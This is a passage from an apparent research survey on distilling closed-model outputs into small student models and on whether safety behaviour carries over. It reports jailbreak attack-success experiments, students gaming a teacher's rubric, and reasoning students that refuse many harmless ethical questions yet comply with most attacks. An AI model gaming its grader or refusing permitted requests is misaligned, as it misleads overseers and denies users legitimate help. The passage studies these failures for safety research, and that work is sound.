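That margin is too small to show that SODA is better, because the two sets of scores come from different procedures. Chen and colleagues copied GAD's scores from the original GAD paper, which used responses sampled at a temperature of 0.8. They generated SODA's responses with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, and GPT-4o graded each pair in both orders. The reduction in computation is much larger and doesn't depend on the judge.

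The 3-billion-parameter Qwen student did best when the rejected responses were its own. It scored 49.2 on the held-out prompts, compared with 48.0 when the rejected responses came from a Llama model and 47.7 when they were deliberately poor ones from GPT-4o-mini. Seeing its own characteristic faults is useful to the student.

Fresher responses made the results worse. Replacing the snapshot with new responses at step 100 lowered the score to 48.5, and at step 200 to 47.8. Chen and colleagues explain that the student's later responses are no longer reliably worse than the teacher's. DPO still pushes the student away from them, because it labels responses only by which model wrote them. GRPO doesn't have this problem, since it compares the student's responses with one another. Chen and colleagues expect even the original snapshot to become unreliable for students of around 72 billion parameters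 or more.

*Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested DPO on an already fine-tuned student, with the teacher's response as chosen and the student's own response as rejected. In most of the paper's text tests, this did worse than stopping after fine-tuning.

### Positive-unlabelled distillation: the student grades itself

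Kou and colleagues' own method also needs only one teacher response per prompt, but it uses that response as a positive example, meaning one they assume is good, rather than as the winner of a pair. It leaves the student's responses unlabelled because some may be just as good. They used only the teacher's text, as they would have to with a closed model.

After a round of imitation, the student writes $K$ responses to each prompt. It then sees the teacher's answer and gives each of its own responses a score, $s_k$. It also scores the teacher's answer against itself, which gives a baseline $s^*$. With $r_k = s_k - s^*$, each response gets a target weight

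$$w_k \propto \sigma(\gamma r_k)\,e^{\,r_k/\tau}$$

where $\gamma$ and $\tau$ control how strongly the weights favour the best responses. Training moves the student's relative probabilities for the $K$ responses towards these weights, with a KL penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned model. If the teacher graded the student's responses instead, 1,000 prompts with eight responses each would need 8,000 gradings. This method needs 1,000 teacher responses.

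Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, compared the students' answers with GPT-4o's. The Qwen student's win rate rose from 53.8% after imitation to 58.8% on one writing task, and from 61.3% to 72.4% on geometry problems. The method also did best on the other text tasks and on two tasks with images. Kou and colleagues didn't compare it with a version in which the teacher grades, so we don't know how much worse the students do with a weak grader.

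Their theory doesn't settle this. It proves that the weights keep the order of the student's scores, and that the average score under the weights is within $\tau\log K$ of the best one. But the scores in their examples lie between 0 and 1, and at the setting they used, $\tau = 1.2$, the permitted gap exceeds 1 whenever there are three or more responses, so any weighting would satisfy the bound. Both results also concern the student's own scores, which can be wrong. Kou and colleagues acknowledge that self-grading may fail when the student is weak or the task needs fine judgement.

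### ROPD: the teacher writes a marking scheme

A closed teacher can't supply token probabilities for a student's answer, but it can read the answer and comment on it. Hong and colleagues' rubric-based on-policy distillation (ROPD) uses this ability in four steps:

1. The teacher writes four answers to a prompt and the student writes eight.
2. The teacher reads all twelve and writes a rubric of 4 to 12 yes-or-no criteria, each with a weight from 1 to 5. It aims for criteria that its own answers usually meet and the student's often don't.
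3. The teacher marks each student answer against the rubric without seeing its own answers or knowing who wrote the one it is marking.
4. The share of the total weight that an answer earns is its reward, and GRPO updates the student.

One of their examples asks for a number $n$ that makes $n^3+3n^2+2n+1$ divisible by 2,024. None exists, because the first three terms always add to an even number, so the whole expression is odd. One student answer factorised the expression correctly but missed the final argument, and earned 17 of 22 points. Another, which invented a derivation and guessed 337, earned 5. When asked for a single overall grade instead, the judge gave 0.70 and 0.55, a much smaller difference.

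With GPT-5.2-chat as the closed teacher, ROPD raised Qwen3-4B's score on AIME 2024 from 24.2% to 65.0%. Using a single overall grade instead of a rubric raised it to 62.5%, so most of the gain came from having a strong model grade the student's answers, and the rubric added a little more. Gains outside mathematics were much smaller. The score on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, rose from 35.7% to 36.5%.

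A rubric built from only one teacher answer led to a lower score (47.1%) than a rubric written from the prompt alone (60.8%). Criteria based on a single answer probably penalise other valid methods.

In the earlier experiment with an open teacher, ROPD averaged 45.9%, compared with 32.8% for on-policy distillation using the teacher's token probabilities. ROPD passed distillation's best AIME 2024 score after 1,600 training examples, compared with 15,400 for distillation. Hong and colleagues link this to a weakness of the token scores. Among student answers, rubric rewards ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 90% of the time, while the teacher's log-likelihood did so only 35% of the time. The teacher often assigned higher probability to fluent but wrong answers than to correct ones in an unfamiliar style. For mathematics, the hidden probabilities may therefore be less valuable than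 a teacher's written judgement, although the training signal in on-policy distillation also depends on the student's probabilities, which this ranking leaves out.

The method uses the teacher heavily. One pass over about 17,000 problems takes roughly 68,000 teacher answers, 17,000 rubrics and 136,000 markings. Hong and colleagues estimate the API cost at about $1,500. They found that students gamed the rubric in under 2% of responses, mostly early in training.

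### EvoOPD: hints that the student never sees in use

*EvoOPD* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the teacher's comments to recover a token-by-token signal. It treats the comments as privileged information, meaning information available only during training. The closed teacher is Gemini 3.6 Flash.

The student writes eight answers, and an automatic checker marks each right or wrong. Gemini reads the wrong ones, locates the error and writes a hint $z$ without giving away the final answer. The software then calculates how the hint changes the student's probability for each token it has already written:

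$$\delta_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, z, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If the hint lowers a token's probability from 0.6 to 0.2, $\delta_t$ is −1.1. If the drop is large enough and the token is in the passage Gemini flagged, training penalises that token more than the rest of the wrong answer, up to a fixed limit. Both probabilities come from the student, so the method needs neither the teacher's probabilities nor a shared tokeniser. The hint can't turn a wrong answer into a rewarded one, because the checker determines which answers are rewarded.

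Zhu and colleagues also keep a set of rules for what to ask Gemini. They review it once before training and eight times during training, and adopt a revision only if its hints help the current student repair more of its errors. The table shows the percentage of problems that Qwen3 students solved without hints:

| Student and task | Before training | Imitation | GRPO with the checker alone | ROPD | EvoOPD |
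|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, mathematics | 7.8 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 22.6 | 25.0 |
| 4B, mathematics | 16.5 | 16.5 | 35.7 | 38.1 | 40.4 |
| 8B, mathematics | 16.4 | 16.6 | 32.8 | 45.2 | 46.9 |
| 1.7B, code | 34.0 | 34.0 | 36.3 | 34.6 | 37.4 |
| 4B, code | 44.0 | 43.9 | 46.0 | 45.6 | 47.5 |
| 8B, code | 48.3 | 48.3 | 51.9 | 49.1 | 53.3 |

Reinforcement learning with only the checker, and no teacher, accounts for 19 of the 24 points that the 4-billion-parameter student gained in mathematics. ROPD did worse than this baseline on code for all three students, so its advantage in mathematics may not carry over to other tasks.

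The form of the hints also affected scores. In mathematics, the smallest student scored 16.5 without hints, 18.0 with free-form hints, 20.9 with fixed rules for requesting them and 25.0 with evolving rules. That last run used 187 million teacher tokens. The method was tested on one teacher and one family of students, and it requires an automatic checker, which excludes most ordinary chat.

### What does each method ask of the teacher?

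| Method | Teacher's task | What scores the student's responses | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAD | One stored reply per prompt | A discriminator, retrained throughout | 30 hours on 16 H100s (14B student) |
| SODA | One stored reply per prompt | Nothing; authorship sets the label | 4 hours on 8 H100s (7B student) |
| Positive-unlabelled | One reply per prompt | The student, with the teacher's reply as a guide | No total given |
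| ROPD | Four replies per prompt, a rubric and a marking for every response | The teacher | About $1,500 in API fees |
| EvoOPD | Hints on wrong answers and revised rules for requesting them | An automatic checker, with the student's own probabilities | 187 million teacher tokens (1.7B student, mathematics) |

GAD and SODA can train on a data set that someone else collected, even if the teacher is no longer available. ROPD and EvoOPD need access to the teacher throughout training, so if the closed service changes during that time, the reward changes too. They may still be worth using for reasoning tasks, where they have produced much larger gains over imitation than GAD has for chat.

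The evidence for GAD, SODA and positive-unlabelled distillation comes almost entirely from model judges. The scores for ROPD and EvoOPD are more reliable, because mathematics problems have known answers and programs can be run. But ROPD's reward during training still comes from a model's judgement, and the same model wrote the example answers and marks the student's.

None of these papers reports refusal rates, attack success rates or any other direct measure of safety. The chat evaluations score helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail, while the others test writing, mathematics, code, science, images and instruction-following. The closest is ROPD's test on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where the score rose from 83.3 to 84.9. However, HealthBench measures the quality of medical answers, not resistance to misuse. Hong and colleagues warn that a student could absorb a teacher's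 prejudices through its rubrics and recommend auditing the criteria, but don't report an audit.

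## Do a stronger model's responses make good safety preference data?

They can, if the labels reliably identify the safer response. In the most direct test, Wang and colleagues trained small models on preference pairs that always favoured GPT-4o's response, and on average the models still answered more than half of a set of harmful requests. When a reward model ranked each small model's own responses instead, the models answered about one in seven. Both the responses and the way they were labelled changed, but the full results suggest that the labels matter more.

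### Seven ways to build safety pairs

The students were six open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Each first had supervised fine-tuning on 50,000 general samples and 50,000 from SafeRLHF, a safety data set. Wang and colleagues then used seven methods to build seven sets of preference pairs for the same 10,000 SafeRLHF prompts, and trained each student on each set with DPO at $\beta = 0.1$.

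They tested the resulting models on 100 prompts from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. GPT-4o rated each reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The attack success rate is the percentage of replies rated 5.

| Chosen and rejected responses | What sets the label | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Average of six students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's over the student's | Authorship | 56 | 66 | 53.8 |
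| A larger open model's over the student's | Authorship | 50 | 68 | 54.8 |
| The data set's preferred response over the student's | Authorship | 64 | 68 | 56.5 |
| Best over worst from six small models | Reward model | 26 | 40 | 28.3 |
| The data set's original pairs | People | 27 | 41 | 25.7 |
| Best over worst from 11 models, including GPT-4o | Reward model | 30 | 39 | 22.2 |
| Best over worst of the student's own | Reward model | 16 | 29 | 14.3 |

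Wang and colleagues conclude that models learn safety best from their own outputs. Self-generated pairs did give the lowest rate for all six students, and a repeat with prompts from another safety data set supported this. But the largest difference in the table is between pairs labelled by authorship and pairs labelled by a judgement. For every student, all four kinds of judged pair beat all three kinds labelled by authorship.

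Other models wrote both responses in the data set's original pairs, so these pairs were fully off-policy, yet they led to about half the attack success of GPT-4o's pairs. In the third row, people had preferred the chosen response to a different one, not to the student's, so the label only records where each response came from. Those chosen responses came from modest Alpaca-type models and worked about as badly as GPT-4o's, so the teacher's strength doesn't seem to be the problem.

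Average scores for general abilities differed little among the same seven methods. With pairs built on 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 63% on five tests of knowledge and reasoning under every method, and Llama-3.1-8B stayed between 56% and 58%. Scores on individual tests sometimes differed more. Mistral-7B-v0.3 scored 37% on the knowledge test MMLU after training on GPT-4o's pairs, compared with 47% after training on UltraFeedback's original ones, but it gained a similar amount on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. These training runs were separate from the safety ones, so they don't show whether the safety-trained models kept their general abilities.

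### Why did a near-zero loss not make the models safer?

The DPO loss fell almost to zero within the first few training steps when GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses and the student wrote the rejected ones. It fell much more slowly when the student wrote both. Wang and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to tell chosen responses from rejected ones. It separated them almost perfectly in the GPT-4o pairs, but its scores for them overlapped in the pairs written entirely by the student.

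They infer that the students learned superficial marks of GPT-4o's writing instead of learning to refuse. This fits the mathematics of DPO, which rewards whatever distinguishes the teacher's responses when pairs are labeled by authorship. Pairs that are too hard to separate can also fail, because the two responses may hardly differ in safety. Across all the students and data sets, attack success was lowest when the pairs were moderately hard for the classifier to separate.

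A low loss has misled other developers. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes three failed attempts to use DPO to stop a Portuguese-language model with 1.7 billion parameters from complying with harmful requests. In one attempt, the training measure of how well the model separated chosen from rejected responses reached a perfect 1.0, but the text it generated didn't change.

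Wang and colleagues tried to find the superficial feature responsible. They ran three controls on the pairs that used the data set's preferred responses, where attack success started at 51%:

- Matching the average lengths of the chosen and rejected responses gave 49%.
- Removing stray formatting, such as speaker labels and list symbols, gave 60%.
- Keeping only pairs whose two responses were equally relevant to the prompt gave 53%.

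None of these removed the effect. They didn't run the controls on GPT-4o's pairs, where a distinctive house style could matter more.

There may be a simpler cause, which they didn't test. The students had already had safety fine-tuning, so they probably refused some of the 10,000 prompts. Labeling by authorship marks those refusals as rejected, even where GPT-4o also refused or gave a partial answer. DPO then lowers the probability of the student's own refusals, and likelihood displacement could move some of that probability towards compliance.

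### How far can the result be trusted?

The gap for Llama-3.1-8B, 56% against 16%, is more than six times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Smaller differences are less certain. For Qwen2.5-7B, the 10-point gap between self-generated pairs and the pool of 11 models is only about 1.5 standard errors.

The comparison also depends on how attack success is measured. A second measure in the paper searches replies for stock refusal phrases and counts an attack as successful if it finds none. By this measure, attacks on Llama-2-7B succeeded slightly more often after training on self-generated pairs (66%) than on GPT-4o's (64%), although the other five students still did better with their own. For one Mistral model trained on the data set's original pairs, attack success was 90% by keywords but only 4% by GPT-4o's ratings. The keyword search misses refusals in unusual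 wording, while the GPT-4o measure doesn't count replies rated 4.

The full table of safety results has no figures for the students before DPO, so GPT-4o's pairs may have made them less safe or may just have failed to make them safer. Wang and colleagues also didn't test harmless requests, so a student that had learned to refuse almost everything would have looked very safe.

### A closed teacher can supply useful refusals

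Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Not Universal*, got a much better result from pairs that also combined a closed teacher's response with the student's. Their prompts were jailbreaks, written to get around a model's refusals, and asked for hate speech about minority groups. The chosen response was a refusal by Google's closed model Gemini, and the rejected one was a harmful reply from the student, a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters.

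The student trained without any prompts about Native Americans, yet its defence rate (the share of attacks it resisted) on those prompts rose from 32% to 73%. When training instead left out one style of attack, which presents hate speech as an exercise in logic, the rate on that style rose from 6% to 39%.

A classifier could presumably tell Gemini's refusals from a small Llama's harmful replies easily, so easy separation doesn't by itself ruin safety data. Brito and colleagues also used a majority vote of three open-weight judges to mark the content of each response as safe or harmful, so every pair contrasted a refusal with actual compliance. They didn't test harmless prompts either, so some of the gain might still come from indiscriminate refusal.

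Smaller-scale evidence also supports selecting preference data carefully. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) reports that DPO on filtered, contrasting pairs made Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct more resistant to one type of attack than DPO on the original preference data did.

### Is a gap between two weak models enough?

Preference labels based on which model wrote each response work surprisingly well for general skills. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison et al., 2025) proposes that a student model can learn from the difference between two responses even if neither is better than its own.

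In their simplest demonstration, they counted bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct used an average of 5.9 per response. Supervised fine-tuning on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned almost every word into a heading. The preferred response in each pair had more headings, and DPO pushed the model in that direction far beyond the three in the examples.

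A simplified mathematical model explains how two poor teachers can improve a better student. Each model is a linear classifier, represented by a vector, and $\alpha$ is the cosine of the angle between that vector and the correct one. Training pushes the student towards the chosen teacher and away from the rejected one, and it helps if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0 N > 0$$

The subscripts $c$, $r$ and $0$ stand for the chosen teacher, the rejected teacher and the student. $N$ measures how much the push reinforces the student's existing errors. If the chosen teacher is right 70% of the time, the rejected teacher 60% and the student 80%, the first term is about 0.10. With more than 2,000 dimensions, $N$ is small enough for at least 90% of such teacher pairs to help, because unrelated errors rarely point in the same direction. The first term is negative if the chosen teacher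 is worse than the rejected one.

Geng and colleagues then tested the idea on Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the fine-tuned model from which the Allen Institute made Tülu 3. They paired responses from two small open models and always preferred the larger model's response. The responses in the original Tülu 3 pairs came from much stronger models, and GPT-4o judged them. In the table, the safety gap is the chosen teacher's jailbreak resistance minus the rejected teacher's, and higher scores are better.

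| Preference data | General average | Refusal of unsafe prompts | Resistance to jailbreaks | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2 | 96.2 | 90.1 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 96.1 | 89.2 | +4.3 |
| Llama 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 96.5 | 82.0 | +6.1 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | 63.0 | 95.6 | 79.1 | – |
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 96.3 | 74.7 | −13.5 |

The best weak pairs matched the original data on 11 general benchmarks but reduced jailbreak resistance the most. Geng and colleagues suggest this happened because the pairs favored responses from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, which is easier to jailbreak than the smaller one. That can't be the whole explanation, since the larger Llama model is harder to jailbreak than the smaller one, and training on that pair still lowered resistance by eight points. Geng and colleagues also suspect that the prompts, which were the same in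 every data set, may not have brought out useful differences in safety. The original Tülu 3 pairs show that using a judge doesn't solve that problem.

General scores rose with the quality gap between the preferred and rejected responses up to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Training the student to prefer a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model's responses to those of the 32- or 14-billion-parameter version made it worse. Both responses in each pair were far better than the student's own, and training lowered the probability of both.

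### When does the chosen response's quality matter?

Pan and colleagues trained the same Tülu student and found that the chosen response matters more than the rejected one. Better chosen responses, with the gap held roughly constant, raised the student's win rate on the chat test AlpacaEval 2 by 7 to 9 points. A wider gap with the same chosen responses added only about 1 point. Geng and colleagues, however, found little benefit from chosen responses much better than the student's own. The two papers differ partly in what they measured, and a chat win rate may favor polished answers more than an average over 11 benchmarks does. Pan and colleagues also judged the quality of responses by a reward model's scores, and they did not test safety.

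They also studied what happens when a developer keeps a strong model's responses as chosen and has the current student write a new rejected response at every step. Early in training, the DPO gradient is close to

$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

The second term averages to zero because the student has just written $y_l$, which leaves the gradient of supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. As training continues, a penalty for moving away from the reference model also appears. In their experiment on UltraFeedback prompts, this form of DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2 and plain fine-tuning scored 35.8. The two methods differed by less than a point on four other tests. A developer who keeps regenerating the rejected responses is therefore doing extra work mostly to imitate the chosen ones.

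Whether the student should write both responses depends on how good it already is. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, compared UltraFeedback's stored responses, from a mix of closed and open models, with responses that the student had just written. The same small preference model labelled both sets, so the comparison isn't confused by authorship labels. The table gives AlpacaEval 2 win rates, adjusted for length:

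| Student | Before this round | After stored responses | After its own responses | Comparisons the student's responses won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 | 62% |
| Zephyr-7B, fine-tuned only | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 | 40% |
| Zephyr-7B, after one round on stored responses | 20.8 | 23.8 | 33.3 | 66% |
| Phi-2 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 23% |

Sun and colleagues describe two stages of training. A weak student first needs varied examples of good responses, which it can't yet write itself. Later, it benefits more from choosing among its own responses. The last column shows the results of their test for which stage a student is in. The preference model compares the student's responses with the stored ones, and if the student wins less than half the time, the stored responses should help more. The test failed for a Zephyr model that had first trained on its own responses,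 which won 58% of comparisons but still gained more from the stored responses.

This test needs only text and a judge, so it also works with a closed teacher. Sun and colleagues used it for helpfulness. For safety, the judge would have to compare how safe the responses are, because a student can converse well and still rarely refuse harmful requests.

### Can a student write its own safety data?

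*THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get refusals from reasoning models that often comply with harmful requests. Each harmful prompt was preceded by an instruction telling the student that the prompt was harmful and that it should refuse. The student also answered harmless prompts without the instruction. A safety classifier, Llama-Guard-3, removed unsafe responses, and the student was trained on the rest with the instruction taken out. Because this is supervised fine-tuning rather than DPO, it tests which model should write the responses without the complication of preference pairs.

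The argument for self-generated data is that it changes the student least. Let $r$ be any distribution over responses that the classifier accepts, $a$ the share of the student's own responses that it accepts, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{+}$ the distribution of those accepted responses. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = -\log a + \mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}^{+})$$

The first term is the same for every source of data, and the second is zero only for the student's own accepted responses. The added instruction shifts the student away from this ideal on harmful prompts. The equation does not show which data produce the safest student.

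Lee and colleagues compared their method with two data sets, SafeChain and STAR-1, whose responses came from larger open teacher models. The safety score is the average of three rates of harmful replies and the refusal rate on harmless prompts, so lower is better. The reasoning score is average accuracy on four tests.

| Training data | Qwen3-4B safety | Qwen3-4B reasoning | R1-Distill-8B safety | R1-Distill-8B reasoning |
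|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.6 | 74.5 | 39.1 | 67.7 |
| SafeChain | 31.6 | 73.9 | 33.7 | 64.1 |
| STAR-1 | 20.4 | 74.6 | 13.6 | 64.5 |
| Self-generated (ThinkSafe) | 5.1 | 77.2 | 19.1 | 67.6 |

ThinkSafe had the best safety score for six of seven students. The exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, where STAR-1 was safer but refused 12% of harmless prompts, compared with 1.6% for ThinkSafe. The methods also differed in data set size and training settings. Llama-Guard-3 filtered ThinkSafe's data and scored most of the safety tests, which may favour ThinkSafe.

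A more controlled experiment weakens the case that self-generated data are inherently safer. Lee and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B write refusals with the same instruction, then trained each model on the other's refusals. The DeepSeek student's safety score improved by 14.3 points with Qwen's data, compared with 8.0 points with its own. But reasoning scores fell for both students, by 22.6 points for Qwen. For these models, the clearest benefit of training on their own data was that it preserved their other abilities.

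Training on the student's own responses isn't enough without the instruction. In another version, Lee and colleagues sampled five ordinary responses to each prompt and kept one only if all five were safe. Qwen3-8B's safety score, where lower is better, rose slightly from 19.6 to 21.3, whereas ThinkSafe lowered it to 4.5. A prompt that the student answers safely half the time passes this filter only 3% of the time, so the data consist mostly of prompts that the student already answers safely.

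ThinkSafe also assumes that the student has already learned something about safety. A model without that knowledge may not produce any good refusals. Menezes and colleagues used responses from the model itself in one of their failed DPO attempts, and their model became safe only after supervised fine-tuning on a dedicated safety set.

### What to do with closed-model text

These results may be explained by safety preference data working only when the label tracks safety, the prompts bring out a real difference in safety, and the student can already produce some safe responses or gets examples from elsewhere. Which model wrote a response is a reasonable label for general quality, since the stronger model usually does better, but a poor label for safety. This explanation remains an inference because no experiment has yet varied the author and the label separately with a closed teacher.

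A developer with stored closed-model replies should therefore not mark them all as chosen on safety prompts. A better approach is to sample the student on the same prompts, check both responses with a safety classifier, and keep the pairs in which the closed model refused and the student complied. If the student almost never refuses, the closed model's refusals are probably more useful as examples for supervised fine-tuning. Once the student sometimes refuses, its own filtered responses are a better source than the closed model's and are less likely to damage its other skills.

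The developer also has to test more than plain harmful requests. Every version of the Tülu student still refused about 96% of those, including the one whose resistance to jailbreaks had fallen by 15 points.

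## Do the closed model's safeguards carry over?

Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that models built through illicit distillation are "unlikely to retain" the safeguards of the originals. In October, it added that such models have in practice come out "without proportionally robust safeguards", and named Zhipu as an example. Anthropic is an interested party, so its claims need checking against other evidence.

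The claim is partly right. Some of a closed model's protections can't reach a student through text, and further training on harmless data can weaken the student's existing refusals. But a student can learn to refuse from its teacher's replies, and no public evidence shows that distillation is why some of the accused labs' models refuse so little. The October statement describes only the finished products, so it could be true even if distillation had no effect on safety.

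### What can a student learn from the text?

*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), distinguishes model-level safeguards from system-level ones. Model-level safeguards are behaviors, such as refusing requests, that training builds into the weights. System-level safeguards are software around the model, such as the classifiers on Claude Fable 5.

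A student model can learn little from system-level safeguards, such as a classifier that blocks requests or sends them to a fallback model. The classifier affects which responses the student's developer can collect, but training on those responses doesn't give the student the classifier. An open-weight developer can build its own, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without it. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, points out that after an open release, the developer also can no longer detect misuse, control who has access or withdraw the model. This applies to every open-weight model, including those trained without a closed model's text.

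A small model can learn to refuse from the teacher's replies, but only if the developer sends prompts that the teacher refuses. Anthropic says the three labs it accused in February mostly wanted coding, tool use and reasoning, and that DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers. Such prompts rarely lead to refusals, so even a very large collection of replies could contain almost none.

The developer may then delete the few refusals in the data. A filter for helpfulness can remove them as failed answers, and a filter that keeps only correct final answers removes all of them. Suppose a developer collects 200,000 replies, 1% of them to harmful prompts, and the teacher refuses 95% of those prompts. The data then contain 1,900 refusals and 100 harmful answers. Deleting the refusals leaves 100 harmful prompts, all of them answered, so the student would be safer if the data had no harmful prompts at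 all. Nobody outside the commercial labs knows how often the labs delete refusals.

A careful teacher's text also contains many examples of careful behaviour. Gudibande and colleagues found that students imitating ChatGPT became less toxic, and Brito and colleagues used refusals from Gemini to make a small Llama model resist attacks. A lab can also choose which restrictions to copy. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer away from such subjects. If so, the restrictions DeepSeek added were not the ones Anthropic cares about.

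### Harmless training data can weaken refusals

In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) started with small chat models that already refused most harmful requests. They trained each one on Dolly, a set of about 15,000 ordinary instructions with reference answers. Half of the distillation loss came from those answers and half from forward KL to a larger open model of the same family, such as Llama-3.1-8B for the 3-billion-parameter Llama student. The KL half requires the teacher's probabilities, so nobody could repeat the experiment exactly with a closed teacher.

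Budathoki and colleagues also varied the prompt template. Chat models normally receive conversations with special markers that show where each turn begins. Some students were trained with these markers and others on plain text, but all were tested with the markers, as a user would encounter them. The table gives attack success rates on two collections of harmful requests. Plain fine-tuning used only the reference answers, with no teacher.

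| Student and test | Before training | Plain fine-tuning, with chat markers | Distillation, without chat markers | Distillation, with chat markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, HarmBench | 12.2 | 22.5 | 29.8 | 39.8 |
| Llama 3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 28.7 | 27.4 | 30.9 |
| Gemma 2B, HarmBench | 11.6 | 13.3 | 14.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 53.2 | 19.2 | 51.4 |
| Qwen 3B, HarmBench | 17.7 | 31.9 | 17.8 | 30.8 |
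| Qwen 3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 41.7 | 34.9 | 41.0 |

Distillation with chat markers raised attack success in every row, though the data contained nothing harmful. The students also got better at following instructions, more so with the markers than without.

Plain fine-tuning weakened safeguards about as much as distillation did for Gemma on SORRY-Bench and for Qwen on both tests. Most of the loss in those cases seems to come from further training on harmless chat data, whoever wrote it. This is relevant to closed teachers because black-box distillation is usually plain fine-tuning. Llama on HarmBench is the clearest case where using the teacher's probabilities weakened safeguards further.

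In Budathoki and colleagues' results, the combination of teacher and student templates seems to matter more than either template alone, though they conclude that the student's matters more than the teacher's. Llama's attack success on HarmBench rose by 28 points when both models used chat markers and by 18 when neither did, but it hardly changed when only one of them did. Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench rose by 35 points when both used the markers and by about 3 or less in the other three combinations. A student may learn less from a teacher that reads the prompt in a different format. A developer who queries a chat service and trains a chat model on the replies is closest to the combination that did the most damage, in which both models used the markers.

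### Reasoning students kept some good habits and lost others

DeepSeek trained a family of small reasoning models on text from its own open model, R1. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared such models with ordinary chat models from the same Qwen and Llama families. All figures are percentages, and lower is better in every row.

| What the test measures | Chat models | Students of R1 |
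|---|---|---|
| Toxicity under neutral instructions | 17.72 | 20.28 |
| Toxicity when told to avoid it | 13.46 | 13.77 |
| Stereotyped answers under neutral instructions | 4.91 | 10.50 |
| Stereotyped answers under a general jailbreak | 1.82 | 8.75 |
| Personal data leaked after examples of leaking | 96.53 | 49.70 |
| Personal data leaked after examples of refusing | 22.36 | 5.12 |
| Refusals to judge harmless ethical questions | 0.52 | 32.00 |
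| Success of attacks from HADES, a set of harmful prompts | about 20 | about 80 |

The students of R1 scored close to the chat models on toxicity and much better on protecting personal data, but they were about twice as likely as the chat models to give a stereotyped answer under neutral instructions. They did badly on the last two rows, which bear most directly on refusals. They refused nearly a third of harmless ethical questions. But most attacks designed to produce harmful answers succeeded, so a student that writes inoffensive text can evidently still comply when attacked.

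Kini and colleagues measured the difference between two complete training recipes, so their results don't show that distillation removed safeguards. DeepSeek built its students of this size from base models or from Qwen's mathematics models, not from the chat models in the comparison, so the students never had the chat models' safety training.

The choice of teacher doesn't explain the results either. Kini and colleagues put models trained on reasoning traces in a separate group, which did much worse, with 41.93% toxicity under neutral instructions and refusals on 82.73% of the harmless ethical questions. But one model in that group, s1.1, also learned from R1's reasoning, on only about 1,000 problems. Students of the same open teacher can evidently turn out very different, depending on how much of its text they train on and what that text covers.

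Kini and colleagues suggest that developers watch the KL divergence from the chat model, averaged over the new model's responses, as a warning sign. The calculation doesn't involve the teacher, so it also works when the teacher is closed. On the harmless ethical questions, the divergence was 27 for R1's 1.5-billion-parameter student and 410 for the s1.1 model of the same size, which fits the difference in their groups' refusals. But on the toxicity prompts, it was 357 for R1's student, even though toxicity in that student's group barely rose. A large divergence means that a model has changed a lot, but not necessarily that it has become less safe.

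### Does a safer teacher make a safer student?

The students above picked up their safety behaviour as a by-product, whereas in deliberative alignment the developer teaches it on purpose. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) gave open teachers harmful and harmless prompts, each with the relevant safety policy, and stored the teachers' reasoning and responses. They used a safety classifier to remove the bad responses and fine-tuned each student on the rest. They left the policy out of the prompts during fine-tuning so that the student would learn to apply it from memory.

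The experiments used seven teachers, including QwQ-32B and models of up to 70 billion parameters trained on R1's responses, and six students with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Larger teachers gave fewer harmful responses on the training prompts, but their students weren't reliably safer. For a given student, some strong teachers gave worse results than weaker ones. But the 14-billion-parameter Qwen student lost about half its score on general tests when its teacher had only 1.5 billion parameters.

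The safety training was also unreliable from one response to the next. Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight responses to each harmful prompt. In many cases where a student's single response had been unsafe, more than half of the eight were safe. To find where the unsafe ones came from, they compared the trained student $\pi_\theta$ with the student before training, $\pi_0$, at every token of a response:

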